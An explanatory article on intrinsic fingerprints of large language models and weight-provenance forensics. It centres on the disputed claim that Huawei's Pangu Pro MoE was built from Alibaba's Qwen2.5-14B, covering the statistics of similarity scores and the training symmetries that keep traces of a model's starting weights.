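# Intrinsic fingerprints of large language models, and whether continued training is enough to copy a model

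## What it means to copy a language model, and what a fingerprint is

A large language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training it on text. Someone who wants the benefit of that training without doing it has two options. With access to the weights, they can train them further on their own data and release the result under a new name. If they can only send the model questions, they can collect its answers and train their own model on them.

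If someone takes a model's weights, the question is whether further training can hide where they came from. Training another model on the original's answers raises a different question, which is how much of the original's behaviour the imitation learns. People tend to confuse the two questions because both acts look like theft of a model, but evidence that settles one may not help answer the other.

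The phrase "continue training is not all you need" is about concealing a copied model. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) tried to determine from two models' weights whether one had been developed from the other or from scratch. They argued that even very long further training leaves a recognizable trace of the original model, and on that basis they accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. They did not test how well anyone can imitate a model from its answers.

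Weights are often easy to get because many developers publish them, usually under a licence that requires credit or restricts commercial use. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes one case of a broken licence and one of a leak. In 2024 the makers of a model called Llama3-V were found to have built it from another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, without giving credit, and they withdrew it after public criticism. In January of that year an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to the sharing site Hugging Face. The chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model leaked by an employee of a business partner. When a company keeps its weights on its own servers, a copier can mostly get only the model's answers, though *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites work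 in which attackers extracted precise internal information through queries alone.

### Inside a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer as keeping a running vector for each token, which each part of the network reads and adds to. The vector starts as a row of the embedding matrix, a table with one row of numbers (an embedding) for every token in the vocabulary. It then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

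The attention block has four kinds of weight matrix. The query matrix $W_Q$ acts on the current token's vector $x_i$ and the key matrix $W_K$ on an earlier token's vector $x_j$, and the match between the two results sets how much the current token draws on the earlier one:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(x_i W_Q)(x_j W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the two vectors under comparison, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The current token then receives $x_j W_V W_O$, weighted by token $j$'s share, where $W_V$ is the value matrix and $W_O$ the output matrix. In the feed-forward block, one matrix expands the vector, a non-linear function acts on each number in it, and another matrix shrinks it again. Many recent models add a third matrix as a gate.

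Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input. Unlike the weights, they change with the input. An investigator can compare two models by looking at the weights in their files, or by running both on the same sentences and looking at the activations.

Developers draw a model's weights at random before training. For the small transformers in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), each weight comes independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and, for most matrices, variance $1/D$, where $D$ is the length of the running vector. Training then shifts the weights in many small steps towards values that predict text better. Two teams that use the same design and data still start from different weights, because the chance that millions or billions of random numbers all match is practically zero. A team that starts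 from someone else's model inherits that model's random starting values and the changes training has made to them.

### Ways of altering a trained model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a fairly small dataset, chosen for a task or a style. Continued pretraining is the same operation on a much larger scale and with broader data. For example, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme, adapted two of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models to Southeast Asian languages. AI Singapore trained the 30-billion-weight model on 150 billion further tokens, which took a little under five days on 32 graphics processors, and the 120-billion-weight model on 33.5 billion. It is open about the models' origin and includes "Nemotron" in their names.

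Some alterations make a model smaller or mix it with others. Quantization stores each weight less precisely, for example in 8 bits instead of 32. Pruning removes units or whole layers. Meta's Llama 3.2-3B, for instance, started from a pruned Llama 3.1-8B, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) shows which layers of the larger model the smaller model's layers came from. Merging combines the weights of two or more fine-tuned models into one, in the simplest case by averaging them.

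Upcycling makes a model larger, usually by turning it into a mixture of experts. Each layer then holds many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. In *Marco-MoE*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) turned Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a model of 0.6 billion weights, into models of 8 billion and 17.3 billion. They cut the feed-forward matrices of each layer into slices, eight for the smaller model and four for the larger, and expanded these into 232 or 256 experts. Because identical copies have trouble specializing, they also overwrote randomly chosen rows and columns with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Then they trained the result on about 5.1 trillion tokens.

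A developer who skips the overwriting can start with an exact functional copy. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), on Nvidia's training software, describes how to duplicate the slices and the router weights so that the enlarged model gives the same output as the original when training starts.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without copying weights between them. The student may start from its own random weights or be an existing model. For example, after the continued pretraining, the SEA-LION team had its models write answers and a stronger teacher score them token by token. A released model can therefore inherit its weights from one model and part of its behaviour from another.

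### Fingerprints and watermarks

An intrinsic fingerprint is a measurable property that a model acquires from its random initialization and training, without anyone deliberately adding it. It can be a statistic of the model's weights or a pattern in its activations or answers. Shao and colleagues divide fingerprinting into extracting the property from the original model and then checking whether the suspect model has a close enough match. An investigator has white-box access if they can inspect the suspect model's weights, and black-box access if they can only send it questions.

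An injected fingerprint is a secret response or signal that the owner trains into a model to recognize it later. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) mentions the simplest version, a random string that the owner makes the model memorize. If someone else's model has also memorized the string, that is probably not a coincidence. Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, used a less conspicuous fingerprint. They fine-tuned models on 100 ordinary news texts, then tested whether a suspect model still gave those texts a higher probability than slightly altered versions of them, using a second model trained on similar texts as a check. Both methods require the owner to add the fingerprint before releasing the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues, in *REEF*, note that injecting a fingerprint also requires extra training and does some harm to the model's general abilities.

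A text watermark marks what the model writes. In the scheme Yoon and colleagues describe, a secret key splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the software that picks each token slightly favours the green ones. If the green list covers half the vocabulary, ordinary text will be about half green, and a long passage that is 65 per cent green probably came from the marked system. The owner has to control the software that picks the tokens, because someone who takes the weights and runs them with their own software produces unmarked text. Some schemes train the signal into the weights instead, but in their survey Xu and colleagues still class these as text watermarks because their purpose is to trace text.

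Researchers use the word "fingerprint" differently. Shao and colleagues call an injected fingerprint a watermark and use "fingerprint" only for properties that nobody planted. The survey by Xu and colleagues uses "fingerprint" for both and calls the planted kind "invasive". A claim that fingerprints survive fine-tuning can therefore mean different things in different papers.

The owner of a public model cannot plant a secret in copies that other people have already downloaded. But those copies contain whatever pattern the training left in them, and an investigator can measure it at any time. If the original and the suspected copy are both public, the investigator needs no help from either developer. An owner who plants a random string can calculate beforehand how unlikely a chance match is. Nobody designed the intrinsic pattern to be distinctive, so someone has to measure how often unrelated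 models match, or derive that rate from assumptions about how people train models.

### Shared weights and similar behaviour

Zhu and colleagues define independence in a way that separates the two kinds of copying, by treating only the starting weights as random. Under this definition, two models with separate random starts are independent even if they learned from the same data or one was distilled from the other. Shared weight origin is therefore a fact about the models' history that their present behaviour does not determine.

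| | Similar behaviour | Different behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared weight origin** | A model and its quantized copy | Qwen3-0.6B-Base and the 17.3-billion-weight model that Jiang and colleagues grew from it |
| **Separate weight origin** | A teacher and a student that began from its own random weights | Two models trained separately on different text for different uses |

The SEA-LION models also show that training can change a model's behaviour substantially without changing its origin. The larger model started from Nvidia's weights, and its score on the team's own test of Southeast Asian languages rose from 49.30 to 63.44 after continued pretraining and the further training that followed.

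Language models tend to resemble each other even when they have no common origin. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the activations of seven open models, none derived from another, on the same 200 questions. It uses a similarity index, corrected for a known bias, on which 1 is a perfect match. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. The average fell to 0.46 when the trained weights were replaced with random ones, so a good part of the similarity came from training, probably because the models learn similar tasks from similar text. Qwen3-1.7B-Base was even slightly closer to Qwen2.5-7B-Base (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674). Those two base models come from the same company, and the index measures activations rather than behaviour, but this kind of similarity is still poor evidence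 that one model's weights were copied from another's.

Models can share an origin without any wrongdoing. The SEA-LION team, for example, used Nvidia's weights and credited them. A fingerprint can help establish whether a developer's account of a model is true, but whether a licence allowed the use is a separate question.

### False positives, AUC and p-values

A fingerprinting method typically produces a similarity score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a pair of models is reported as derived. Suppose a method scores seven pairs of models whose history is public. Three derived pairs score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and four independent pairs score 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. With a cut-off of 0.65, the method catches two of the three derived pairs and wrongly reports one of the four independent pairs, a false positive rate of one in four. A cut-off of 0.80 would remove the false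 positive and still catch the same two derived pairs.

The AUC (area under the curve) covers all possible cut-offs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen derived pair scores above a randomly chosen independent pair. In the example, the derived pair scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible comparisons; the exception is a derived pair at 0.60 against an independent pair at 0.70. The AUC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC can overstate how suitable a method is for making accusations, because a few independent pairs with very high scores barely lower it. Shao and colleagues therefore also report the part of the AUC at false positive rates of 5 per cent or less.

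We can calculate a p-value for one new pair by ranking its score among those of independent pairs. For example, a suspect pair might score 0.85, higher than all four independent pairs. If the suspect models were also independent, and otherwise comparable, their score would be equally likely to take any of the five places in the ranking, so it would rank first one time in five. The p-value is therefore 0.2, which is weak evidence against independence but the lowest value possible with only four pairs for comparison. If there were 99 independent pairs, all with lower scores, the p-value would be 0.01.

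A p-value is calculated by assuming that the models are independent, along with everything else in the statistical model, so even a p-value of 0.01 would not mean a 1 per cent chance that they are independent. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists that interpretation as a common misreading. A small p-value also does not show which assumption failed. For example, if the suspect models share an architecture and the comparison pairs do not, the architecture alone might account for the high score.

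The number of tests also matters. Zhu and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models, and 141 of those pairs were independent. A p-value cut-off of 0.05 would on average flag about seven of the 141 by chance, though the related pairs had p-values far below 0.05. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses stricter cut-offs when there are many tests, to keep the risk of even one false positive across the whole set at a chosen level. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes existing methods for lacking a provable limit on their errors, and proposes a test that holds the rate of false attributions to a set level even when a model has several ancestors.

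## The Pangu Pro MoE case and the standard-deviation fingerprint

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch. Four days later Yoon and colleagues, who call themselves the Honest AGI Community or HonestAGI, posted their paper on GitHub. They claimed Huawei had upcycled Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 Alibaba model that has no experts.

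If the accusation is true, Pangu is a rare public example of a copied model that stayed recognizable through a great deal of further training. Otherwise, a very simple fingerprint led to a false accusation against a large company. Most of the argument has been about a single correlation of 0.927 between the two models.

### From weights to a correlation

The method reduces each attention matrix to its standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers in the matrix spread around their average. Yoon and colleagues calculate it for the query, key, value and output matrices of every layer:

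$$\sigma_l^M=\mathrm{std}(M_l),\qquad M\in\{Q,K,V,O\},\quad l=1,\dots,L$$

Here $M_l$ is the matrix of type $M$ in layer $l$, and $L$ is the number of layers. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so its fingerprint consists of 192 numbers. Shuffling the rows or columns of a matrix does not change its standard deviation, so a copier cannot disguise a copied model this way. HonestAGI chose the attention matrices because upcycling changes the feed-forward matrices directly and a copier can easily alter smaller components such as biases.

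The next step normalizes each of the four sequences over the layers:

$$\hat\sigma_l^M=\frac{\sigma_l^M-\mu^M}{s^M}$$

The mean of the sequence is $\mu^M$ and its standard deviation is $s^M$. After this step only the shape of the curve matters: where along the depth of the model the spread of the weights rises and falls. The similarity of models $A$ and $B$ for one type of matrix is the correlation of their two curves:

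$$\rho^M=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\sigma_{A,l}^M\,\hat\sigma_{B,l}^M$$

A value of 1 means the curves have the same shape, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one is the mirror image of the other. The overall score is the average of the four correlations.

If one model has fewer layers, HonestAGI stretch its curve to the length of the other. They place layer $j$ of the longer model at position

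$$t_j=(j-1)\,\frac{L_{\text{short}}-1}{L_{\text{long}}-1}$$

on the shorter one, whose layers they number from 0, and read the value off a straight line between the two nearest layers.

Suppose the query matrices of three very small models have the standard deviations below. Model C has only three layers, and the values in italics come from interpolation.

| Layer | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
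| 1 | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.033 | *0.012* |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.033 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.039 | *0.016* |
| 5 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.018 |

Normalization turns model A's values into −1.41, 0, −0.71, 1.41 and 0.71, and model B's into −1.35, −0.34, −0.34, 1.69 and 0.34. Multiplying the two sets layer by layer and averaging the five products gives a correlation of 0.95. Model B's weights have a wider spread in every layer, but its curve rises and falls in nearly the same places as A's. Model C correlates with A at 0.80, even though its values form a straight line.

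### The match between Pangu and Qwen

Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B correlate at 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key, 0.939 for the value and 0.973 for the output matrices, an average of 0.927. To find out how unusual that is, Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models. Most pairs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, while pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. HonestAGI emphasized the high value for the output matrices because, they said, continued training usually changes these more than the others, but they offered no evidence for that.

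HonestAGI also tried the method on models whose origin is public. Nvidia made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, and the two models' curves are almost identical. The same is true of OpenR1-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, two reasoning models that outside teams developed from Qwen2.5-7B. The closest parallel to the accusation is Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from its own Qwen-1.8B, and its attention curves stayed similar to the original's. HonestAGI describe these matches from plots and give no correlations in the text. It would be useful to know whether the upcycled model scored above or below 0.927.

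The feed-forward matrices of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also have similar curves. By contrast, HonestAGI show that Qwen2.5-14B differs clearly from Qwen2-57B-A14B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. However, their formulas cover only the attention matrices, and they do not explain how they reduced the many experts in each layer to one value.

*LLM-Fingerprint*, a re-upload of the project by the GitHub user sweetsky123, includes more comparisons made after readers had commented. One concerns biases, which are fixed vectors that some models add to each token's queries, keys and values. Alibaba used them in its Qwen models up to version 2.5, but most other developers of open models don't use them. Pangu has them, and their standard deviations follow nearly the same curve as in Qwen2.5-14B, with a spike in the early layers. This looks suspicious, but because so few other models have these biases,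 it is hard to tell whether the spike is specific to Qwen's weights or typical of any model with this design.

The normalization weights, which rescale the running vector before each attention block, gave a similar result. Pangu's curve was closer to Qwen2.5-14B's than to those of two other Alibaba models. HonestAGI also ran the models on about eight million tokens from The Pile, a public collection of text, and compared the size of the activations in each layer, where Pangu again resembled Qwen. HonestAGI noted that activations commonly grow with depth in models of this type, so some of this resemblance would be there even if the models were unrelated.

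### Huawei's denial and the missing repository

Noah's Ark Lab, Huawei's AI research division, rejected the accusation on 5 July, the day after the paper appeared. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said it had not built Pangu through "incremental training of other manufacturers' models". It cited its own architectural innovations and said Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei’s AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025) describes such a public rebuttal as unusual for the lab.

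Huawei's stated grounds do little to settle the matter. A company can continue training someone else's model on its own chips as easily as it can train a new one. Upcycling changes a model's architecture, so a new architecture doesn't rule out copied weights. Of Huawei's statements, only its flat denial contradicts HonestAGI's claim. Training logs or checkpoints from the first days of training would be much better evidence, because a model that starts from random weights predicts text very badly at first, unlike a copied one.

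Huawei did acknowledge reusing other people's code. Zhang (2025), in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* for the Chinese outlet Yicai, reported the lab's statement that its team had used open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Bloomberg Law quotes the lab as calling this "common practice" and reports that it said it had kept to the licence terms. The admission answers one of HonestAGI's points. Huawei's published code still contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", according to Zhang (2025) in the business site TMTPost, which shows that someone at Huawei worked from Alibaba's program files. Those files describe how to run a model but contain none of its trained weights, so a developer can use them and still train a model from scratch.

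Meanwhile, the original analysis disappeared from GitHub. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that it was still available through the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The re-upload describes the disappearance as inexplicable, and its owner made it read-only on 31 July. It is unclear who removed the original or why.

The re-uploaded page also mentions messages from several people who said they worked on the Pangu team. They said the accusation was true and that a version of another Huawei model, Pangu Ultra MoE, was very similar to DeepSeek-V3. Other anonymous posts to the project alleged that the team had changed the model's vocabulary, which would explain why Pangu and Qwen split text into different tokens. HonestAGI called the messages unverifiable because it could not confirm the senders' identities and Huawei had not released Pangu Ultra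 MoE. The accounts may be true, but they add very little evidence.

It is also unclear who HonestAGI are. Their paper lists six names, one shared email address and no institution, while the TMTPost report mentions an unnamed author who claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. HonestAGI say they have no interest in the outcome, but readers cannot check this. They also hurt their credibility by writing that core contributors to Pangu were probably aware of misconduct and by speculating about commercial and political motives, since no one could infer either from the standard deviation of a matrix.

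Some of their references look invented. They credit ProFLingo, an earlier fingerprinting method, to Sun, Liu and six others, but Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, list its authors as Jin, Zhang and three others. Three more entries have preprint numbers that end in consecutive digits, although they supposedly come from three different months. Language models make this kind of error when they write bibliographies, and it suggests that nobody checked the paper carefully. It doesn't affect the central calculation, which anyone can repeat on the published weights.

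In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) wrote a year later that no neutral party had been able to rerun the numbers during the dispute. That seems too strong, because both models' weights were public and the calculation takes a few lines of code. It is harder to decide what a result of 0.927 means.

### How much a correlation of 0.927 can prove

Yoon and colleagues mention that they calculated p-values for their correlations. The usual p-value for a correlation treats each data point as independent of the others, but neighbouring layers of a transformer tend to have similar standard deviations. A standard correction replaces the number of layers with a smaller, effective number:

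$$L_{\text{eff}}\approx L\,\frac{1-r_A r_B}{1+r_A r_B}$$

Here $r_A$ is the correlation between the values of consecutive layers in model $A$, and $r_B$ is the same for model $B$. If both were 0.9, 48 layers would count as only about five independent points. A correlation of 0.927 has a p-value below $10^{-20}$ with 48 independent points, but about 0.02 with five. The values of $r_A$ and $r_B$ for Pangu and Qwen may well be lower than 0.9, but HonestAGI describe no correction of this kind.

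If the spread of the weights generally grows with depth across transformers, any two models will correlate, as models A and C do in the example above. Correcting the sample size cannot fix this separate problem. One can check for it by subtracting the best-fitting straight line from each curve and correlating what is left. In the example, A and B still correlate at 0.88 afterwards, while C has no variation left to compare. HonestAGI did not report such a check. Interpolation slightly worsens the problem for models of unequal depth, because it fills in values that lie exactly on a line between their neighbours.

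Shared trends do appear to affect the method. HonestAGI concede on the re-uploaded page that some models overlap in their value and output matrices, the two types on which Pangu and Qwen correlate most strongly. The query and key matrices, where the two models' correlations are 0.867 and 0.928, may therefore be more informative.

HonestAGI replies that one or two overlaps could be coincidence, but that Pangu has too many, in attention, feed-forward blocks, biases, normalization weights and activations. This would be a strong argument if the overlaps were independent, but two teams that use the same design, similar settings and some of the same code might well get several similar curves at once. Huawei's admission about code makes this more plausible, although it does not show that the similarities would be as close as the ones HonestAGI found.

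The comparison group is also small. Of the fourteen models that HonestAGI lists, nine are Alibaba's, three are Llama models (one of them Nvidia's fine-tune of another), and the other two are Pangu and OLMoE, a mixture of experts from the Allen Institute for AI. Apart from Alibaba and Huawei, the list includes only two organizations that trained their models from scratch, Meta and the Allen Institute. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 from such a group is weak evidence of how often independent developers produce similar curves. Pairs within the Qwen family also reach 0.9, which is close to Pangu's score.

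Chen and colleagues later tested the method, which they call PDF (parameter distribution fingerprint), on a broader selection. They compared eight models from seven organizations, which gave them 27 pairs of independent origin. Fifteen of these pairs scored above 0.7, and five scored at least as high as Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B:

| Independent pair | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-7B | 0.956 |
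| Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | 0.952 |
| Yi-6B and DeepSeek-7B | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | 0.931 |
| Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B | 0.928 |

Pangu and Qwen would rank sixth out of 28 pairs by the method in the previous section, which gives a p-value of about 0.21. This is only a rough guide, because the other 27 pairs reuse the same eight models and those models are smaller than Qwen2.5-14B. Still, the evidence is far too weak to support an accusation of theft.

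All the low scores in the table by Chen and colleagues involve Gemma-7B or Falcon-7B. Among the other six models, every independent pair scored at least 0.745, and the average was 0.89. The most likely reason is that these six have much the same design, while Gemma and Falcon differ from it in several ways. A fair comparison group for Pangu would therefore be models with architectures similar to Qwen2.5-14B's. Separately trained models from one developer can score even higher, as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B do at 0.984.

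These figures seem to conflict with Trace, a score that Chen and colleagues propose themselves. Trace takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights in each matrix and correlates these values across layers. For weights that average about zero, this quantity is the standard deviation multiplied by a constant, so the two methods should give nearly the same result on the same matrices. Yet Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B score 0.928 on PDF and only 0.170 on Trace. Trace also includes the three types of feed-forward matrix, but their correlations would have to average about −0.84 to account for the gap, which is hard to believe. Chen and colleagues may have calculated PDF differently from HonestAGI, for instance by joining the four curves into one before correlating them. The score would then also reflect differences between matrix types that many models share.

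HonestAGI found that most pairs score between 0.3 and 0.7, but Chen and colleagues found that most score above 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir use the lower range as a reference point for modelDNA, their tool for comparing a model with a database of possible ancestors. But they treat the standard-deviation curves as only one of four signals, which also include direct comparisons of sampled weights, and they do not compare curves layer by layer if the models differ in depth. They also print the scores of unrelated pairs next to each result, which they describe as a lesson from the Pangu dispute. Until someone recalculates the scores of independent pairs with HonestAGI's exact formula, 0.927 is little more than a reason to look more closely at Pangu.

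The scores of models known to be derived from others are also inconclusive. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, fine-tuned models scored at least 0.997 against their base models, and Pangu's score is clearly lower. This does not rule out copying by Huawei, because upcycling followed by long training would presumably change the curves more than fine-tuning does. Both independent models and heavily modified copies might therefore score in Pangu's range.

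### A match between individual coordinates

A more telling test checks whether individual numbers in the two models correspond. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Ruichong Zhang, August 2025) compared the embeddings of the tokens that both vocabularies contain. Its method, MDIR, finds the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's, then checks whether that rotation pairs up their coordinates one to one. If two models started from separate random weights, there is no reason for the 700th coordinate in one to correspond to any particular coordinate in the other.

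Pangu's vocabulary has 153,376 tokens and Qwen2.5-14B's has 151,665, and Zhang found 101,486 that appear in both. On these tokens, the match between the models' coordinates scored 3862. Two identical models would score 5120, the length of Qwen2.5-14B's embeddings, and by Zhang's formula a score of about 280 would pass his very strict threshold for significance. He reports a p-value of $10^{-3{,}222{,}373}$.

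Zhang warns that rounding errors make p-values this small unreliable and that the true value is probably much larger, though still extremely small. The gap between the score of 3862 and the threshold of 280 is more informative. Even if numerical errors had doubled the score, the correct score would still be about seven times the threshold.

He found similar matches in the attention blocks and in Pangu's shared expert, a feed-forward block that processes every token. The shared-expert match is weaker evidence than the embedding match because, as he notes, independent models can develop similar feed-forward units. He concluded from all this evidence that Pangu Pro MoE reuses weights from Qwen2.5-14B.

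Zhang ran few controls, but they address the main concern, which is that models with separate origins might also match. The method found no significant match between Llama-3.1-8B and either of two Qwen models, or between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Small models that Zhang trained himself on the same data from different starting weights did not match either. Shared architecture, shared code and similar training text could all plausibly raise a correlation between standard deviations, but they would not be expected to line up thousands of coordinates. If his calculation for Pangu is correct, the result is very hard to explain unless the weights have a common origin.

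However, that conclusion depends on one paper, and its 2026 version lists Pangu Pro MoE as a model of unclear origin, a weaker verdict than Zhang gave in August 2025. An independent replication would be valuable and quick, since according to Zhang the whole analysis takes less than an hour on a personal computer. For now a shared origin looks probable, mainly because of the embeddings, but neither Huawei nor an independent body has confirmed it.

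A match would also not show which of the two models came first, because the test is symmetrical. Zhang infers the direction from the dates, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B about nine months before Pangu appeared. That inference is reasonable, but it relies on the public record rather than the weights. The test also cannot easily identify the exact model that someone copied. It finds a strong match between Qwen2-7B and its successor Qwen2.5-7B, so a match with Qwen2.5-14B might equally mean that someone copied a fine-tuned version of that model.

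Even a confirmed copy would not tell us how much further training a fingerprint can survive. HonestAGI give Huawei's reported training for Pangu as 13 trillion tokens in their analysis and 15 trillion in their conclusion. They present this as proof that traces of Qwen survived one of the longest training runs on record. But the figure comes from Huawei's technical report, which they accuse of fabrication. If Huawei did start from Qwen's weights, its account of the training is wrong on a central point, and the true number of additional tokens could be far lower. To measure how long such traces last, researchers need models whose full training history they know.

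## Why traces of the starting weights survive training

The match between Pangu's coordinates and Qwen's is evidence of copying only if a copied model keeps its coordinates through long training and separately trained models do not end up with the same ones. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026), a later version of the MDIR paper, argues for both conditions from the symmetries of a neural network.

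### Changes to the weights that leave the model's output alone

Many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function. The hidden units of a feed-forward block have no natural order, for example, so a developer can swap two of them, along with the weights leading in and out, and the output stays the same. An attention head has a continuous version of this freedom. If $R$ is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or a reflection, then $RR^{\top}$ is the identity, and multiplying both the query and the key matrix by $R$ leaves every attention score unchanged:

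$$(x_iW_QR)(x_jW_KR)^{\top}=x_iW_QRR^{\top}W_K^{\top}x_j^{\top}=(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^{\top}$$

The largest family of such changes rotates the running vector. If someone rotates every token's embedding and adjusts each matrix that reads from or writes to the running vector to match, the model will give the same answers as before. A vector of length $n$ can rotate in $n(n-1)/2$ independent directions. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba model with $n=896$, that is 400,960 directions.

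Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. Since rotated versions of a model all have the same loss, the gradient has no component in the direction of a rotation. Zhang and Goldstein conclude that training changes what the model computes but keeps the rotation set by its random starting weights. Two models with the same starting weights should then have nearly the same rotation, even if they train on different data, while models with separate starting weights should have unrelated rotations.

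Suppose, for example, that a model has only two weights and its loss depends only on the distance of the point $(w_1,w_2)$ from the origin, so rotating the point around the origin doesn't change the loss. The loss is lowest at a distance of 1. From a start at (3, 4), gradient descent moves straight towards the origin, through (2.4, 3.2) and (1.8, 2.4), and stops at (0.6, 0.8). The distance has fallen from 5 to 1, but the weights are still in the ratio 3 to 4, so anyone who sees the final point can tell the direction of the starting point from the origin.

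The link between symmetry and training is older than its use in forensics. *Neural Mechanics* (2020) derived several quantities that stay constant under gradient flow, an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. For instance, if rescaling a group of weights doesn't affect the loss, the length of that group as a vector stays constant.

### Where the argument is exact and where it is approximate

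Part of the argument holds for real training as well as for gradient flow. *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) points out that each finite step of gradient descent is also at right angles to the symmetry direction. Zhang and Goldstein conclude from this that the rotation stays constant, which does not follow in general.

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, give a counterexample with two 2×2 matrices, $U$ and $V$, in a network that computes $UV^{\top}x$. The network has four independent directions of symmetry but only three independent conserved quantities, and rotation is the direction without one. The loss never pushes the weights in that direction at any single step, but a series of steps can still add up to a rotation, much as a falling cat can turn over in mid-air without any overall spin.

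In an attention head with its own query and key matrices, the conserved quantity is $W_Q^{\top}W_Q-W_K^{\top}W_K$. Nguyen and Montúfar tracked quantities of this kind in a language model they trained with ordinary gradient steps on small batches. The quantities stayed roughly constant while the model improved, but in some parts of the model they became less stable over long runs.

The architecture creates another gap. Many transformers normalize the running vector and then multiply each coordinate by its own trainable weight. A rotation mixes the coordinates, so it is an exact symmetry only if those weights are all equal, as they usually are at the start of training. Once they differ, the symmetry is approximate unless someone first folds them into the next matrix.

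The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. Zhang and Goldstein list several optimizers for which rotating the starting weights rotates the whole course of training. These include plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Muon, a recent optimizer that treats each matrix as a whole. But many developers train language models with AdamW, which lacks this property.

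Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) traces Adam's dependence on the choice of coordinates to this separate scaling. In the two-weight example, Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, so a step size of 1 takes them from (3, 4) to (2, 3) and changes the ratio between them. AdamW also shrinks all the weights by the same proportion at each step, but this shrinking doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates.

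The effect is large in transformers. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) found that Adam trains them less well after a random rotation of the weights. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers that computed the same function at the start but had different rotations in their attention heads. Both models in a pair received the same data in the same order. After one step with Adam, their outputs differed about ten thousand times as much as the outputs of two copies that differed only by tiny random noise. By the end of training, the products of the rotated models' query and key matrices differed by 56 per cent. With plain gradient descent, the rotated pairs stayed as close as the noisy ones.

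This result rules out an exact proof for AdamW, but it doesn't mean that AdamW erases a model's origin. Singh's pairs started in different coordinates, whereas someone who continues training a stolen model starts in the original model's coordinates. Singh also averaged the weights of two models, which only works well if their coordinates agree. Averaging a pair trained from scratch with Adam gave slightly worse predictions, even after Singh rotated one model to match the other as closely as possible. Averaging copies fine-tuned from the published weights of GPT-2-small didn't make predictions worse, which suggests that fine-tuning with Adam mostly preserves a trained model's coordinates.

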